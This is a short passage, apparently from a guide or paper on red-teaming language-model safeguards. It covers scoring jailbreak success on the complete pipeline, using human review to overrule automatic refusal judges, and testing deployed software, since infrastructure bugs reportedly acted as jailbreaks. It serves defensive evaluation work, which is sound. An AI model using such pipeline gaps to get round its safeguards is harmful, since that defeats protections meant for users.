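Finally, testers should count a success only when the complete pipeline delivers a harmful answer, as *SelfGrader* does. Automatic judges make mistakes about this, especially outside English, so *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) let human annotators overrule the automatic judge when the two disagreed about whether a reply was a refusal. Testers should also run the test on the software the company deploys. During Anthropic's own testing, ordinary infrastructure bugs acted as effective jailbreaks, which testing the classifier alone could not have revealed.
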